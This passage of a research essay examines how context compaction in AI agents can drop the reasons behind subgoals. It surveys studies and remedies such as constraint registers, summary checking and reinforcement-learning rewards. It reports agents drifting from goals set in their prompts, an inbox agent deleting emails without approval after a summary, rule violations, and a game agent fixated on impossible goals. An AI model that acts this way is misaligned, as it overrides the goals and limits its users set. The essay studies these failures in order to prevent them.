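If copying is an important cause of drift, compaction might sometimes reduce it. A summary replaces dozens of examples of the agent buying profitable stocks with a sentence or two, so the agent has less of a pattern to copy. But the same summary might also remove the reason for the temporary goal. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

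*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It swapped the goals, so the agent first had to minimize emissions and then return to maximizing profits. The newer models consistently recognized when the temporary phase was over, and most drifted little afterwards. The exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, seemed to know the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively.

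More models had trouble when they inherited another agent's mistakes. GPT-4o mini completed the temporary phase and ten further periods, and then a newer model took over with that history in its context. After a 32-period phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten periods. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the inherited environmental stocks. The prompt in the 32-period test already stated that the model must use the entire budget, including current holdings. In a related test, GPT-5-mini did not follow the goal fully until the prompt stated this, so ambiguous prompts may explain some drift of this kind in other tests.

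An agent that resumes from a summary is in a somewhat similar position, because it also takes over a course of action it can't remember choosing. But Menon and colleagues gave the new model a full history of bad decisions and the correct instructions, whereas a summary has very little history and may omit the reason for the subgoal.

Their goal-reversal test comes closer to removing the basis for a goal. An agent pursued profits for 15 periods, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. The same model continued with its earlier actions still in the context. That history now favoured profits, and so did the simulation's news and messages, which always opposed whichever goal was active. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when its thinking mode was on, and the GPT and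 Gemini models switched immediately.

An agent can keep pursuing a goal after the instruction behind it has disappeared. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed had missed the change or had deliberately followed the earlier context. The test also replaced the old instruction with a contrary one and added pressure towards the old goal, and compaction would not normally do either. Neither study tested a model released in 2026, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models because the best model they tested already did so well on it.

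### False goals in a game of Pokémon

Breunig's *Managing Your Context Is the Key to Successful Agents* quotes a case from Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5, in which an agent running on the model played Pokémon. The agent's context included a goals section and a summary. Sometimes the model made a false claim about the state of the game, and the claim ended up in these sections. Later steps relied on it, and the error could take a very long time to undo. Google DeepMind calls this context poisoning and reports that the model could become "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals".

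Even a fanatically committed agent, as Rao and Georgeff define it, drops a goal once it believes the goal is impossible. The Pokémon agent apparently did not form that belief, because the context that described the goal also contained false information about the game. The obsolete cache is closer to an irrelevant goal, since the agent could achieve it but would gain nothing.

The case shows that an agent can pursue a written goal for a long time despite evidence against it. It doesn't show that a missing reason is responsible, because the context contained false information, as in the inbox experiment, where a summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails. The passages Breunig quotes also don't include how often this happened or how long the agent took to recover.

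The same report describes a problem unrelated to summaries. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google DeepMind calls this observation anecdotal, but it fits Arike and colleagues' explanation of goal drift. The observation is also a reason not to assume that the agent would have abandoned the bad goals if it had kept its entire history.

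None of these results isolates the effect of a missing reason. To do that, researchers would have to give agents summaries that differ only in whether they state the reason for one subgoal, then let the agents discover that the reason no longer holds. If both groups continued pursuing the subgoal equally often, the missing reason would not explain why they continued.

### Has the subgoal become a goal in its own right?

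An agent that builds the cache without knowing why may appear to treat the cache as a goal in itself. Arike and colleagues call it intrinsification when an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective, and they designed their goal-switching condition to look for early signs of it. Philosophers call a goal of this kind final or terminal. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes instrumental values, which people justify by their consequences, from terminal values, which people justify without reference to consequences.

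The agent's goal has arguably changed, because it now pursues the cache without reference to any further purpose. From its behaviour alone, it would be hard to distinguish from an agent that simply wanted shops to have caches. Arike and colleagues deliberately judge agents by their behaviour and make no claims about internal states, and by that standard this behaviour is considerable evidence of a change.

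An agent's stated goal can also change. Arike and colleagues asked each model to state its goal at the end of the runs that combined goal switching with pressure towards profits. In a large majority of these runs, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its original one. The pressure may account for some of this, and the original instruction was still in the context.

One argument against the view that the agent has gained a new goal is that compaction changes only the text. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. If someone restores the sentence about the 400 ms wait, the agent can again compare that figure with the new wait time and stop working on the cache. A person who valued caches for their own sake would not lose interest on learning that the tax service had become faster. The supposed new goal also disappears when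 the session ends, unless the scaffold carries the plan over.

This argument is stronger for the model than for the agent. The agent is the model plus its current context. Its goals for the task are mostly in the context, so they can change while the weights stay the same. No one has also shown that restoring a reason restores the link in practice. The closest evidence is from the inbox experiment, where restating the user's instruction, rather than a reason, made unapproved deletions rarer but did not eliminate them.

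How firmly an agent holds a goal is a separate question from why it holds it, and Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal concerns only the first. Someone can be fanatically committed to catching a particular train without valuing the train for itself. The unsupported cache is more like that kind of means than a final goal. The agent still treats it as work towards finishing a project, and would probably offer a reason if the shop's owner asked for one, but it has lost the information that would tell it when to stop. If that is right, the remedy is to supply the missing text, and retraining the model would be necessary only if agents ignored the reason once they had it.

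An agent that keeps pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it is gone may not be irrational in the usual sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what an agent has reason to do from whether its attitudes fit together. Suppose an agent plans to build a cache because a service takes 400 ms to respond, and compaction then removes that reason from its context. The agent still has good reason to build the cache while the service is slow. If the response time drops to 20 ms, the agent no longer has that reason, but its plan still fits everything in its context.

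Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, argue that agents also pursue instrumental goals differently from terminal ones. They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But when they fetch cocoa powder for the cake, they must avoid wrecking the oven or smashing the eggs, because they still need both. An instrumental goal therefore comes with implicit constraints against making the other steps harder. In a restaurant with several chefs, these constraints extend to the other chefs' work, so a chef should put the eggs back where the others can find them.

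A subgoal that has lost its reason may lose some of these constraints too. Suppose the agent stores the tax rates in a local database that takes 350 ms to read. This completes the plan item, but the checkout still can't finish within 300 ms. An agent that knew the cache was meant to remove a delay would probably reject this design, but one that has only "cache tax rates locally" might not measure the read time.

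Other constraints would survive, because the agent still has the rest of the plan. Wentworth and Lorell's cake baker cares only about its one goal, whereas the summary in the shop example still lists the 300 ms target and might also list an order to leave the invoice run alone. An agent that respects those items will not damage the invoices to finish the cache, and it may catch the slow database when it next times the checkout. Wentworth and Lorell argue from thought experiments, and they propose training systems on shared tasks to see whether such constraints emerge. But even an agent that carefully avoided obstructing anyone else's work could finish a cache that nobody needs, because constraints on how to pursue a goal do not determine when to give it up.

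## Can the agent work out the reason again?

An agent may be able to reconstruct a reason that compaction deleted. Even if its summary contains only "next: finish the tax-rate cache", it can still read the 300 ms target in the task, look at the half-built code and time the tax service again. If agents usually do this when it matters, the main effect of losing reasons is that they repeat some work.

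### The case that the loss is usually harmless

Many scaffolds restate the overall goal after compaction, and the agent's code, tests and notes stay on disk. A capable model also knows a lot about why people build things. If a shop wants a faster checkout and someone has started to cache data from an outside service, the model can guess that the cache is meant to speed up checkout, much as a programmer who takes over a project can often tell why a component exists.

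The best evidence for this view comes from *You don't need long context*, whose agents compacted their context after only 6,000 to 36,000 tokens and received the original task again each time. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were between 3.7 points less accurate and 5.6 points more accurate than with the full history. In the most extreme test, the agent compacted its context after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Claude Opus 4.5 then solved 70.2%, compared with 70.0% with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, compared with 84.4%.

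So these agents didn't need a full record of their reasoning. They may still have needed some reasons, and the summaries may have supplied them. The summaries were supposed to include the plan and anything relevant to future work, but nobody counted the reasons in them. On one benchmark, FRAMES, every compaction setting lowered both models' accuracy, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. FRAMES questions require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, so most of the agent's progress is in the history, as with the web searches in *CompAct-Bench*.

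### Where a lost reason can be found

A rationale usually has several parts, and the agent may find them in different places. Some places are easier to search than others.

| Source | Example | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| The overall goal | The task mentions the 300 ms target, so the cache is probably for speed. | Several purposes may fit the same goal. |
| Files and commit messages | A comment in the code reads "tax call takes 400 ms". | Code often contains a decision without the reason for it. |
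| A saved transcript | The agent searches the old log for "tax" and finds the timing run. | The agent must think of looking there. |
| A repeated observation | The agent times the tax service again. | The result may have changed. |
| The user | The shop's owner said that the service will soon charge for each lookup. | The agent has to ask, and the owner may be away. |

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent relies on its earlier reasoning once the results are in files. They restarted an agent from fixed points in its tasks and varied how much of its reasoning it could see. The agent scored 0.872 on a rule-based measure with the full history and 0.675 with all of its reasoning deleted. But once it had written the relevant code to disk, clearing the reasoning made no difference (0.759 either way). They conclude that old reasoning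 becomes replaceable as its results move into code, files, tool outputs or error messages.

This is good evidence that an agent can continue its work from files, but weaker evidence that it can recover its reasons from them. The half-built cache clearly shows that someone decided to store tax rates locally, but the code contains no trace of the 400 ms wait unless the agent left a comment or a commit message.

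Agents do repeat observations they have lost. When Wang, Luo and colleagues hid an error message an agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*. Two coding agents, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified while the scaffold deleted parts of their history. In half of the configurations, the scaffold deleted material before the agent's next step; in the other half, shown in the table, it always kept the last two turns.

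| Deleted from older turns | Tasks solved by Mini-SWE-agent | Tasks solved by Trae agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| All reasoning text | 74 | 72 |
| All tool output | 69 | 70 |
| Reasoning, tool calls and tool output | 59 | 43 |

Only the losses in the last row were statistically significant. The agents could apparently manage as long as they kept either their old reasoning or the outputs. However, removing both also meant deleting the most text, which may have contributed to the losses.

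In these runs, the agents did extra work to compensate. After losing their earlier reasoning, they wrote up to twice as much new reasoning per turn. After losing tool output, they reread files, and the share of repeated reads rose to as much as 4.6 times its normal level. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues therefore warn that an agent's success after a deletion doesn't show that the deleted material was unnecessary.

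Some observations can't be repeated. *You don't need long context* gives the example of an agent that tosses coins with a tool and later needs the result of a particular toss. Tossing again won't recover that result, so the agent needs a record of it. The reason for a subgoal can also depend on an unrepeatable event. If the shop needs the cache because the tax service failed last Friday, the agent can't observe that failure again, but a saved transcript or server log may describe it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* calls compaction reversible when the original record remains available. It also points out that the agent can read only a small part of a large archive, so the difficulty is finding the right passage.

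### Task scores with different thresholds and methods

Salle and colleagues measured how compaction affects scores on PaperBench, ProgramBench and PostTrainBench. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, the threshold made no measurable difference to scores.

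GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly the same, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion for any model.

Of the two unaffected models, GPT-5.4 is more informative because it compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold, compared with about five times for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's scores did not decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about eight compactions onward. On PaperBench, the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time repeating tests and re-reading files. Compaction may have made the agent lose track of work it had already done, or the repetition may have made the runs longer and so led to more compactions.

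Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and reorient themselves more easily afterwards. Alternatively, models with million-token windows may have been trained more on continuing from a summary. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also compared five compaction methods at the 160,000-token threshold. None beat default self-summarization on any benchmark. On PaperBench, some did worse:

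| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default self-summarization | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also clear old tool outputs | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Also save the transcript to a file | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
| Delete older reasoning blocks first | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Have Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

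The saved transcript didn't help, even though it contained everything the agent had written, including any reasons it had given for its subgoals. The agents may have had little need for the old material, rarely looked for it, or searched it badly. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

Each figure in the table comes from only six runs, because Salle and colleagues ran each configuration twice on each of three PaperBench papers. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the difference between two six-run averages would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.17. A true loss of 0.10 would then usually go undetected, and GPT-5.4's drop of 0.16 would be borderline. There were also 36 comparisons with the default, across four alternative methods, three models and three benchmarks, so one or two might look significant by chance.

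Deleting reasoning may hurt some models more than others. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) concludes this from measurements in 72 experimental cells. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier thinking raised the scores of Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark.

Salle and colleagues did not test the loss of reasons specifically. Their summarization prompt asked for the reasons behind technical decisions, so even the worst summaries may have included some.

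### What these benchmarks leave out

Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the objective is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress stays on disk. The agent can recover most of what it needs by re-reading its own files. It may not be able to recover constraints on how it should work, because these often exist only in the conversation. How well an agent performs with compaction also depends on the task. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which a compacting agent built on GPT-5 scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

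This argument applies to some reasons better than to others. An agent can recover a reason that rests on its files or on a measurement, such as the delay in the tax service, much as it recovers its progress. A reason that the owner mentioned once in conversation is more like a constraint, because no file contains it. The agent's own reasons probably come from files or measurements more often than from conversation, so they should be somewhat easier to recover than users' instructions.

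For studying lost reasons, though, a bigger limitation of these benchmarks is that the paper an agent is replicating or the program it is imitating stays the same throughout the run. The agent may discover that an early conclusion was wrong, but its circumstances don't change as they did when the tax service suddenly improved. An agent that never reconsiders its subgoals therefore loses little, and may score as well as one that recovered every reason.

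The scores also reward finished work and seldom penalize unnecessary work. An agent that added a needless cache would lose no points if its code passed all the tests. Salle and colleagues found a similar problem with broken rules. The ordinary scores stayed flat as the number of compactions rose, but the scores fell when the researchers gave zero to every run that broke a rule. They caution that there were few violations and that longer runs are also compacted more often.

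### Why the agent may not recover the reason

An agent won't look for a reason unless it suspects one is missing. In the experiment by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, the scaffold replaced each deleted output with a short note. The agents went back for these outputs 1.5 to 5 times as often as for outputs still in the context. A summary that omits a reason normally has no such note, and "next: finish the tax-rate cache" reads like a complete instruction.

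An agent that notices a gap may still misunderstand it. In some runs, the scaffold deleted random words, leaving only fragments of the text. Trae agent sometimes mistook these fragments for damage to the project's files and tried to repair the files.

A failure can prompt the agent to look for the reasons behind an earlier decision. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that identifies one function as the cause of a failing test, fixes the function and keeps only that conclusion. If a later test contradicts the conclusion, the agent needs to know which observations led to it and which other explanations it had rejected. But code with an obsolete cache can pass every test, so the agent may never be prompted to ask why the cache is there.

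The agent could ask about the reason for every subgoal after each compaction. With ten open subgoals, two minutes per check and 28 compactions, that would take more than nine hours. If it checks only before time-consuming work, it has to recognize which work will be time-consuming.

The evidence may also have changed. If the agent times the tax service now and gets 20 ms, it can't tell from this that the service once took 400 ms. It might conclude that the reason for the cache no longer applies or that speed was never the reason, since the measurement is compatible with both.

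The agent may also settle on a plausible reason that isn't the original one. This can happen when it invents a reason, which means it thinks of a purpose the subgoal could serve and assumes that this was the purpose. Language models are good at thinking of purposes, so an invented reason can be hard to tell from one the agent recovered, for example from a transcript or a commit message.

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) compared the arguments five language models gave for software architecture decisions with those of human experts. On average, the models found 63% of the experts' arguments, but only 28% of the models' arguments matched one from an expert. Another 65% or so were helpful points the experts hadn't made, and about 3% were misleading.

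The 65% of extra points that were helpful are useful to a software designer, but they can mislead an agent trying to find out why it started something, because they are sensible and still not the reason. The models in the study included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and current ones would probably match the experts more often. But if a decision had several good reasons available, even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell from the decision alone which one was behind it, so the agent would need evidence from outside the summary.

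This mistake can lead the agent to cancel work that is still needed. Suppose the shop wanted the cache to keep selling when the tax service is down. The agent, having lost this reason, sees the 300 ms target and assumes the cache is for speed. It times the service, gets 20 ms and cancels the work. Every step after the assumption is correct, but the shop still can't sell during the next outage.

### When a fresh answer is better than the old reason

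The original reason for building the cache may not show whether the shop needs it today. Suppose the summary still contains "the tax service takes 400 ms", but the service has since become faster. An agent that trusts this line will finish the cache. An agent that has lost the line might time the service to see what the cache would save, find that it takes 20 ms, and stop. The second agent makes the better decision because, without the old figure, it had to measure the current one.

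Working out a reason again can also expose a mistake in the original. The agent may have timed only the first call after a restart, which took 400 ms because the shop's server had to set up a connection, while every later call took 20 ms. A summary that kept the 400 ms figure would keep the mistake, but an agent that timed several calls would probably notice it.

The agent may also find a better use of its time. If it checks what keeps the checkout above 300 ms, it might discover that a slow database query is now the main delay. With the old reason, it would have focused on the tax service.

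An agent that still has the old reason can make all these checks too, and it knows what to measure first. An agent without the reason is most likely to work it out again when the subgoal's value follows from the stated goal and from facts it can observe now. It has almost no chance if the owner ordered the cache because the tax service will charge for every lookup from January, since only the owner can tell it about the fee. The service is fast, the logs show no outages, and every measurement the agent can take points towards cancelling the work.

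## Can compaction be made to keep reasons?

Compaction has to preserve reasons that the agent can't work out again, such as the fact that the tax service will charge for lookups from January. Developers can ask the compactor to keep reasons, store them outside the summary, check each summary before the agent relies on it, train the model to write better summaries, or delete old material selectively instead of summarizing it. Several of these remedies protect users' constraints or raise task success, but no test appears to have measured whether the agent's reasons survived.

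### Asking for reasons in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the compaction prompt, such as "for every open item, state why it is needed". Wang and colleagues tested a similar addition for constraints. To Anthropic's prompt, which doesn't mention constraints, they added an instruction to preserve every user constraint that should govern later responses, including its conditions. On chat histories of 100,000 tokens, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3.

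The sentence helped, but both compactors dropped most of the constraints. A request might still be enough with a stronger model and a more coherent history, since GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt retained 98% of the constraints in the research scenario.

The choice of compactor also affects task success. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, kept the coding agent the same and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 50.5% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks when it summarized its own work, 49.0% when a second model wrote the summaries, and 55.5% when a third model did.

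Min and colleagues compared four existing compaction prompts, all of which include a request for reasons, on 168 AppWorld tasks with a context budget of about 4,000 tokens. One was OpenClaw's, which has the same rationale slot as Pi's template. Another came from Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant, and calls for technical decisions and "WHY they were made". The other two came from ACON, an earlier method for tuning compaction prompts. Agents solved 62.2–71.4% of the tasks with these prompts, compared with 85.7% with the full history. Because all four prompts include the request, its effect can't be determined from this comparison. The experiment also included no deliberate change of circumstances that would make a reason matter.

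A compactor asked for a reason may also invent a plausible one if it finds none in the history. Pi's template lets the compactor write "(none)" under constraints but has no such option for the rationale of a decision. A safer prompt would allow "reason not recorded" and require a quotation from the message or measurement behind each reason. The agent could then see that the reason is missing and measure how long the tax service takes or ask the owner. But changing the prompt won't help if the scaffold deletes the reasoning blocks that contain the reason before the compactor reads the history.

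### Keeping a separate register

Wang and colleagues had more success when they stored the constraints outside the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, along with the agent's preceding message and the constraints already on record. It looks for instructions that should outlast the current request. The test in its prompt is whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. If so, the model writes the instruction as one sentence with a short supporting quotation, and the scaffold adds it to a register. The compactor never edits the register, and the scaffold appends it to the context after every compaction.

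The table shows averages over the compactors they tested it with.

| Scenario | Constraints in the compacted context | Constraints in the register | Compliance without the register | Compliance with the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance was also far higher with the register than with the full history (59–71%), probably because the register puts the constraints at the end of the context, just before the model acts. Reasons would probably benefit from the same position.

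The test favored the extractor because, in the default setting, each constraint that Wang and colleagues planted began with "For the rest of this session", which nearly answers the question in the extractor's prompt. Wang and colleagues don't report how the extractor handled the constraints people had written in GitHub issues, or how often it recorded something that wasn't a constraint.

They tested the extractor only on constraints, and its instructions would exclude almost everything that could explain the tax-rate cache.

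| Part of a possible rationale | Where it appears | Why the extractor would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The tax service takes 400 ms | Tool output | It doesn't read tool output. |
| A local copy would remove the wait | The agent's message or reasoning | It doesn't read reasoning, and it has instructions not to extract anything from the agent's messages. |
| The checkout must take under 300 ms | User's message | It skips instructions that belong to the current task. |
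| The service will charge for each lookup from January | User's message | It skips background facts that imply no rule of behaviour. |

Missing the 300 ms target does little harm, because most scaffolds restate the task. Missing the fee is more serious, because the extractor would discard the only sentence that mentions it.

A register of reasons would need an extractor that also reads tool results and the agent's own messages, which make up most of a coding session. Reading only the user's messages took 0.03 seconds for a research history with one such message and up to 13 seconds for a chat history with hundreds, so reading everything would take considerably longer. The scaffold could reduce this time by running the extractor only when the agent adds a plan item, when the evidence is usually still in the context.

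The register would also need a way to retire entries. Wang and colleagues' version only adds them, which causes few problems as long as users rarely revoke instructions. But an outdated line about the 400 ms wait would have too much influence at the end of the context.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, checks each summary against what the agent does without it. When the context reaches the threshold, the compactor starts writing the summary, but the agent keeps working from the uncompacted context. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web searches or 3.7 in coding tasks. These steps don't depend on the summary, so they can be used to test it.

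A judge model checks whether the summary supports the agent's current plan and contains the facts that the new steps relied on. If the judge scores the summary below 7 out of 10, the system repairs the specific error or omission. The agent then continues from the summary and the new steps.

Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points on web searches and by 2.6 to 8.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Although the judge rejected at most 3.5% of summaries in the searches and 8.5% in the coding tasks, its checking seems to account for the gain, because a version that ran the compactor in parallel but accepted every summary did about as well as ordinary compaction. A judge with only 2 billion parameters preserved most of the improvement. However, the coding agents compacted their context at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the gains may differ at the much higher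 thresholds of commercial scaffolds.

Chen and colleagues argue that the check needs only a few steps because errors show up quickly. In the coding tasks, 88% of compaction errors first changed the agent's behaviour within three steps, and 96% within six. But a missing reason may change behaviour only when circumstances change. If the tax service speeds up the next day, the check will already have ended. The percentages also cover only errors that visibly changed behaviour, so they leave out lost reasons that made no difference during a run.

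The judge considers the agent's thinking, so it could detect a reason missing from the summary if the agent happened to restate it. A scaffold could prompt the agent to state the reason for each open subgoal while the compactor is writing and the agent still has its old context. The judge would then compare the summary with the answers. This would add one short answer to each compaction, and nobody seems to have tried it. The answers would be most reliable at the first compaction, because later contexts begin with a summary that may have lost some reasons.

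### Tuning the prompt by its effects

Min and colleagues developed TRACE, a method that revises the compaction prompt according to how agents behave after each summary, without changing any model's weights. It reuses the comparison from their study of failures after compaction, in which the agent continues from the same point with and without the summary. TRACE counts the actions that fail or repeat an earlier call, and averages over several runs:

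```
score of a summary = failed or repeated actions with the uncompacted context
                     − failed or repeated actions with the summary
```

A higher score means the summary did less damage. At each of 12 compaction points, the compactor writes three summaries, and TRACE keeps the best and the worst. A model reads the 12 pairs, without seeing what the agents did next, and proposes five new prompts. Min and colleagues ran each prompt twice on every development task and chose the prompt with which the agent solved the most tasks in both runs.

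With the tuned prompt, the agent solved 77.1% of the 168 test tasks, compared with 71.4% with OpenClaw's original prompt. The share it solved in both of two runs rose from 59.5% to 67.3%. The tuned prompt also helped another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which solved 84.5% of the tasks with it, 46.1% with OpenClaw's prompt and 82.7% with no compaction. The tuned prompt includes advice on how to log in to AppWorld's applications and pass an access token, so some of the gain may come from summaries that contain information about the environment as well as the agent's progress.

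Judging by its wording, the tuned prompt is probably worse than the original at keeping reasons, though nobody has counted the reasons in the resulting summaries. OpenClaw's original prompt for updating a summary tells the compactor to preserve all previous decisions with a brief rationale. The tuned version limits this to choices that the agent might defend or reuse in a later step, and tells the compactor to drop a decision if its consequence already appears elsewhere, for example under next steps. In the shop, the compactor could delete the line that explains the tax-rate cache because "finish the tax-rate cache" already appears under next steps.

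The rule may have come from Min and colleagues' instructions rather than from the agents' behaviour. They gave the model that proposes prompts a list of things to cut, including "how a conclusion was reached: drop once the conclusion itself is recorded". The 400 ms measurement fits that description. TRACE's score is also unlikely to correct such a rule, because an agent can build an unnecessary cache without any failed or repeated calls. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss silent corruption of the agent's state.

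### Training the model that writes the summary

CompactionRL and RECAP both use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that earned a reward more likely. CompactionRL bases the reward on whether the agent solved the task and applies it to the summaries as well as the actions. Li and colleagues chose not to score summaries separately, because a hand-made quality measure might not reflect which details the agent needs. Their instruction for writing summaries covers the goal, completed actions, observations, unresolved errors, current state and next steps, but not reasons.

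The method raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 6.6 percentage points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, to 66.4%, and by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, to 26.2%. Both comparisons are with the same model using compaction but without this training.

As in *AutoCompact*, this reward teaches a model to keep a reason only if losing the reason makes failure more likely, and an agent that finishes an obsolete cache may not fail. Even when the loss does cause a failure, an early summary gets little of the blame. CompactionRL multiplies the learning signal for each stretch of a run by a weight that depends on N, the number of tokens the model generates in later stretches:

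```
weight = (γλ)^N
```

Here γ and λ are discount factors, and their product is slightly below 1. If the product were 0.9999, to take an illustrative value, a summary would have a weight of about 14% if the model generated 20,000 tokens in later stretches. Li and colleagues use this weighting so that early choices don't get too much credit for a distant outcome. That makes sense for most choices, but the reason for a subgoal may not matter until much later.

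RECAP adds a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome of the task. Jiang and colleagues measure how differently the model acts with the summary than it would with the context that the summary replaced. At each token the agent writes after compaction, they compare the two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the sets are identical and grows as they differ:

```
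D = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )
```

In this formula, p(x) is the probability of option x given the summary, and q(x) is its probability given the old context. Suppose the agent reads that the tax service takes 20 ms, and it can then either stop or continue. It has a 90% chance of stopping with the old context, but only 20% with the summary. Treating this as a single choice, D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If the service were still slow and the agent were as likely to continue with the summary as with the old context, D would be 0.

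RECAP penalizes a summary for the total divergence that follows it, and trains the agent's later actions to resemble the ones it would have taken with the old context. Jiang and colleagues compared RECAP with training on task success alone, using Qwen3.5-4B and a context limit of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy was higher with RECAP, at 62.8% versus 58.2% on web searches and 51.1% versus 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

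By itself, the penalty on summaries lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on searches and raised it by 1.1 points on coding. Training only the later actions raised accuracy by 2.1 points on searches and 0.3 points on coding. The two worked best together, but higher accuracy isn't clear evidence that the summaries kept more of what mattered, and Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether they kept reasons.

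The two rewards would treat a missing reason differently, depending on what happened in the training task:

| Training task | CompactionRL's reward | RECAP's penalty on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The tax service stays slow | Usually the same with or without the reason | Usually small |
| The service speeds up, and the unnecessary cache passes the tests | The same with or without the reason | Higher without the reason |
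| The service speeds up, and work on the cache uses up the agent's allowed steps | Lower without the reason | Higher without the reason |

RECAP could therefore teach a model to keep reasons that the task score does not measure. This can happen only if the model reacts to the change when it has the old context, because RECAP uses that behaviour as the standard. The change must also come before the next compaction, where the comparison ends, and the training tasks must include enough such changes. If such a change followed only 1 in 100 compactions, the average penalty for losing the reason in this example would be about 0.014, which other differences could easily mask.

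Researchers could create the changes themselves by restoring a task to its state at compaction and speeding up the simulated tax service before letting the agent continue from the summary. TRACE already restores the environment in this way, so its comparison could also test whether the agent stops when it should. The tasks would have to include many cases in which the reason still holds, or the model might learn to abandon its subgoals after every compaction.

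### Deleting old material selectively

A scaffold can also remove selected parts of the history and leave the rest as written. Context Window Lifecycle, the scheme in *Beyond Compaction*, divides the history into typed episodes, such as exploration and action, and records which episodes depend on others. In the shop example, the timing run is exploration and the edits to the cache are an action. If the agent declares that the edits depend on the timing run, the 400 ms figure stays in the context as long as the edits do.

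The link records that the edits depend on the timing run, but not why. If the run showed both a 400 ms wait and two failed calls, an agent rereading it could not tell from the link whether the cache was meant to reduce the wait or to handle failed calls. The agent's reasoning during the run might make this clear, if the agent wrote it down. The scheme also gives less protection to a subgoal the agent hasn't started. If "cache tax rates locally" is still only a plan item, there may be no action that depends on the timing run and so keeps it in the context.

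When the persistent context graphs of Yang and colleagues retrieve a failure trace with its diagnosis, the text may explain how the trace relates to the goal. For example, the diagnosis "the checkout is too slow because it waits 400 ms for the tax service" explains why the measurement matters. An item such as "cache tax rates locally" doesn't include that explanation, so a link from it to the timing run would show the agent only where to look.

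Reversible archiving, which keeps the full record outside the context, preserves every reason the agent wrote down, but saved transcripts did not raise scores in Salle and colleagues' tests. A pointer beside each subgoal might help, as in "finish the tax-rate cache (decided at step 212)". It would take only a few tokens and lead an agent with doubts about the cache straight to the decision. But the agent still wouldn't know which fact to watch. If it saw in a log that the tax service had responded in 20 ms, it would have no particular reason to open step 212 unless the subgoal itself mentioned the service's response time.

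## How did earlier planning systems record the reason for each step?

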